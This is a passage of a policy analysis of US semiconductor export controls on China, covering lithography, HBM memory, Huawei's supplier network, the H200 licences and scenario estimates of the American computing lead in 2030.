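Gregory Allen of CSIS replies that China was already trying to replace foreign tools. A government-backed roadmap from 2015 called for domestic suppliers to provide 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes by 2025, and for a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before the controls and somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells, even though the United States had put no export controls on the equipment for making them.

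Allen is right that the ambition came first, but he was writing before the latest rise in domestic purchases. One of his examples also supports Triolo. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time on replacing American technology, although no significant American controls applied to YMTC. The year before, Washington had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and YMTC feared it might be next.

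The controls therefore probably brought forward the use of Chinese etching and deposition tools, perhaps by several years. They also made those tools harder to develop. Allen notes that until October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell Chinese toolmakers important parts and expert advice, and some helped Chinese factories develop advanced processes. The gains have been smallest in lithography, where China most needs a replacement.

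Triolo also describes how Huawei became the centre of a network of about 2,000 companies, with about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. The controls gave these companies a common purpose, but they are far from united. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and the state planning agency back Huawei, while the industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, worries that Huawei has too much influence. Other chip companies are also wary of Huawei.

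### What Beijing did when Washington relaxed

According to Allen, Chinese leaders treated the ZTE case as a turning point. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* reports that Huawei executives have acknowledged that American policy played a part in the company's shift to self-sufficiency. But a different argument is now common in Chinese state media. Ma quotes Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology institute, as saying that the switch to Chinese chips is "an unstoppable trend" whether Washington tightens or eases its rules.

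If Xiang is right, tighter controls can't do much to speed up the switch, because it is happening anyway. Bresnick (2026) uses similar reasoning to defend the controls in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, arguing that Beijing will fund its own chips whatever Washington does and use American ones where they help in the meantime.

The H200 licences partly tested whether China's drive for self-sufficiency depends on US export controls. Washington eased its rules in January 2026, but Beijing kept most of the chips out, so the drive no longer depends on a ban. McGuire had explained China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips, but that now looks wrong, since Beijing restricted the better H200 too. The controls may have convinced Chinese leaders in 2018 or 2022 that they couldn't rely on American suppliers, and lifting one control for a year or two wouldn't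 change their minds.

Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reported that some Chinese analysts thought tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power. That is a notable concession in a state newspaper, and it matches what DeepSeek and MiniMax say about their own shortages.

### Causes other than export controls

Lack of experience explains much of the lag in lithography. SMEE could buy foreign parts for 20 years before the October 2022 rules, yet it sold hardly any of its 90 nm scanners. ASML spent €6 billion over 17 years on EUV, according to ITIF, and had help from its customers' engineers. A Chinese company would have needed many years to catch up even without export controls.

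Memory is similar. Samsung faced no controls at home and still struggled for years to get its HBM approved for Nvidia's chips. CXMT could buy American tools with few restrictions for its first six years and, according to Triolo, did not completely lose access to them until January 2025. By then it was years behind SK Hynix.

Poor coordination has slowed China's efforts to catch up. In March 2026, SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan and other industry leaders criticised the fragmentation of China's tool industry and called for national consolidation. Tom's Hardware sees Shanghai Aishengna, which combined two competing teams of lithography engineers, as the first result. Fragmentation hurts lithography especially, because a scanner's light source, lenses and wafer stage must work together, and a company with a good lens can't sell it if no one is building the scanner.

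Waste probably matters less. Corruption cost the Big Fund money, and Triolo writes that it also made officials slow to spend the third round. But SMIC and CXMT both got enough money to build large factories, so better-run funds would not have solved their main problems.

Foreign companies also keep improving, which is why McGuire expects Huawei's share to shrink even as its output grows. If the computing power of Nvidia's annual output keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, as IFP assumed for 2026, Chinese companies must more than double the computing power of their own output every year to stay at 2 percent. The controls make that harder, but Nvidia and TSMC would have kept improving without the controls.

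### Whether the controls serve American interests

Huang has a lot of money at stake. Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024 and wrote off $5.5 billion when Washington stopped the sales in April 2025, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix. Huang (2026) argued in his written statement that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first.

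Supporters of the controls also have interests at stake. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, competes with the Chinese developers that those controls would slow down. McGuire used to work at the National Security Council, which helps coordinate such policies. Chinese state media, by contrast, have an interest in presenting the controls as useless.

The commercial argument is that sales to China pay for American research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that losing those sales could weaken American chip companies over time. This argument is less convincing while foreign factories are sold out, because Nvidia sells many of the chips that don't go to China to other buyers.

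American toolmakers can also lose business to foreign ones. A European Commission study, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), found that American chip exports fell significantly after unilateral controls, while exports of chipmaking tools from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. American companies may have made some of the tools exported from Singapore. Allen found that the ratio of American toolmakers' sales in China to US tool exports to China rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 3.1 in 2024, largely because the companies shipped more from factories abroad.

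Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two policies. With looser controls, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. With strict ones, Washington would stop smuggling, limit renting and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives the American lead in computing power in 2030 under each policy.

| Growth of Chinese chip production | Looser controls | Strict controls |
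|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5-fold | 17-fold |
| Strong | 3-fold | 5-fold |

If Huang is entirely right that strict controls cause strong growth in Chinese production and looser ones leave it weak, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, 12-fold instead of 7-fold, but Chinese companies would depend much less on American chips after 2030. If Chinese production grows at the same rate under both policies, strict controls also leave the United States with a much larger lead in 2030.

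The choice therefore depends partly on when a lead matters most. Anthropic and others who want tighter controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which would make the next few years decisive. Huang expects AI to develop more gradually, so he puts more weight on keeping Chinese customers. Bresnick adds a military reason for delay, because the Chinese armed forces want American chips and use models that Chinese companies trained on those chips.

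Export controls may at most delay China. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that they can slow China but can't secure lasting American leadership. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little historical evidence that a gap created by such controls lasts long. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

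### Evidence that would tell the accounts apart

Huawei's output in 2027 will be the best early test, because Huawei will have little stockpiled memory left by then. If it makes far fewer than the 750,000 chips with HBM that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, the HBM rule is still limiting its production. If CXMT makes up for the lost foreign memory within a year, McGuire and others have underestimated how quickly Chinese companies can replace what they lose.

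A ban on servicing ASML's machines would test Chinese lithography in the same way. If SMIC depends on ASML's engineers, its output should fall within a year or so. If output doesn't fall, Chinese technicians have learned more than the ban's supporters think.

Testing Triolo's argument requires comparing how fast Chinese suppliers gain share in tools that export controls restrict and in tools they don't. Chinese factories can still import hybrid bonders and wafer-cutting machines freely, but not the best etching tools. If domestic suppliers gain share much faster in the restricted tools, the controls are probably responsible. If they gain equally fast in both, Beijing's own policies are the more likely cause. Researchers would have to rely mainly on purchases from before the end of 2025, because the 50 percent rule then began pushing factories towards Chinese tools of every kind.

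Huang's argument about software would be easiest to test if Beijing let in large numbers of H200s. A return to Nvidia would show that developers had used Huawei's Ascend chips only because they had to. If they kept buying Ascends when they could get enough Nvidia chips, the controls would have helped create a lasting competitor.
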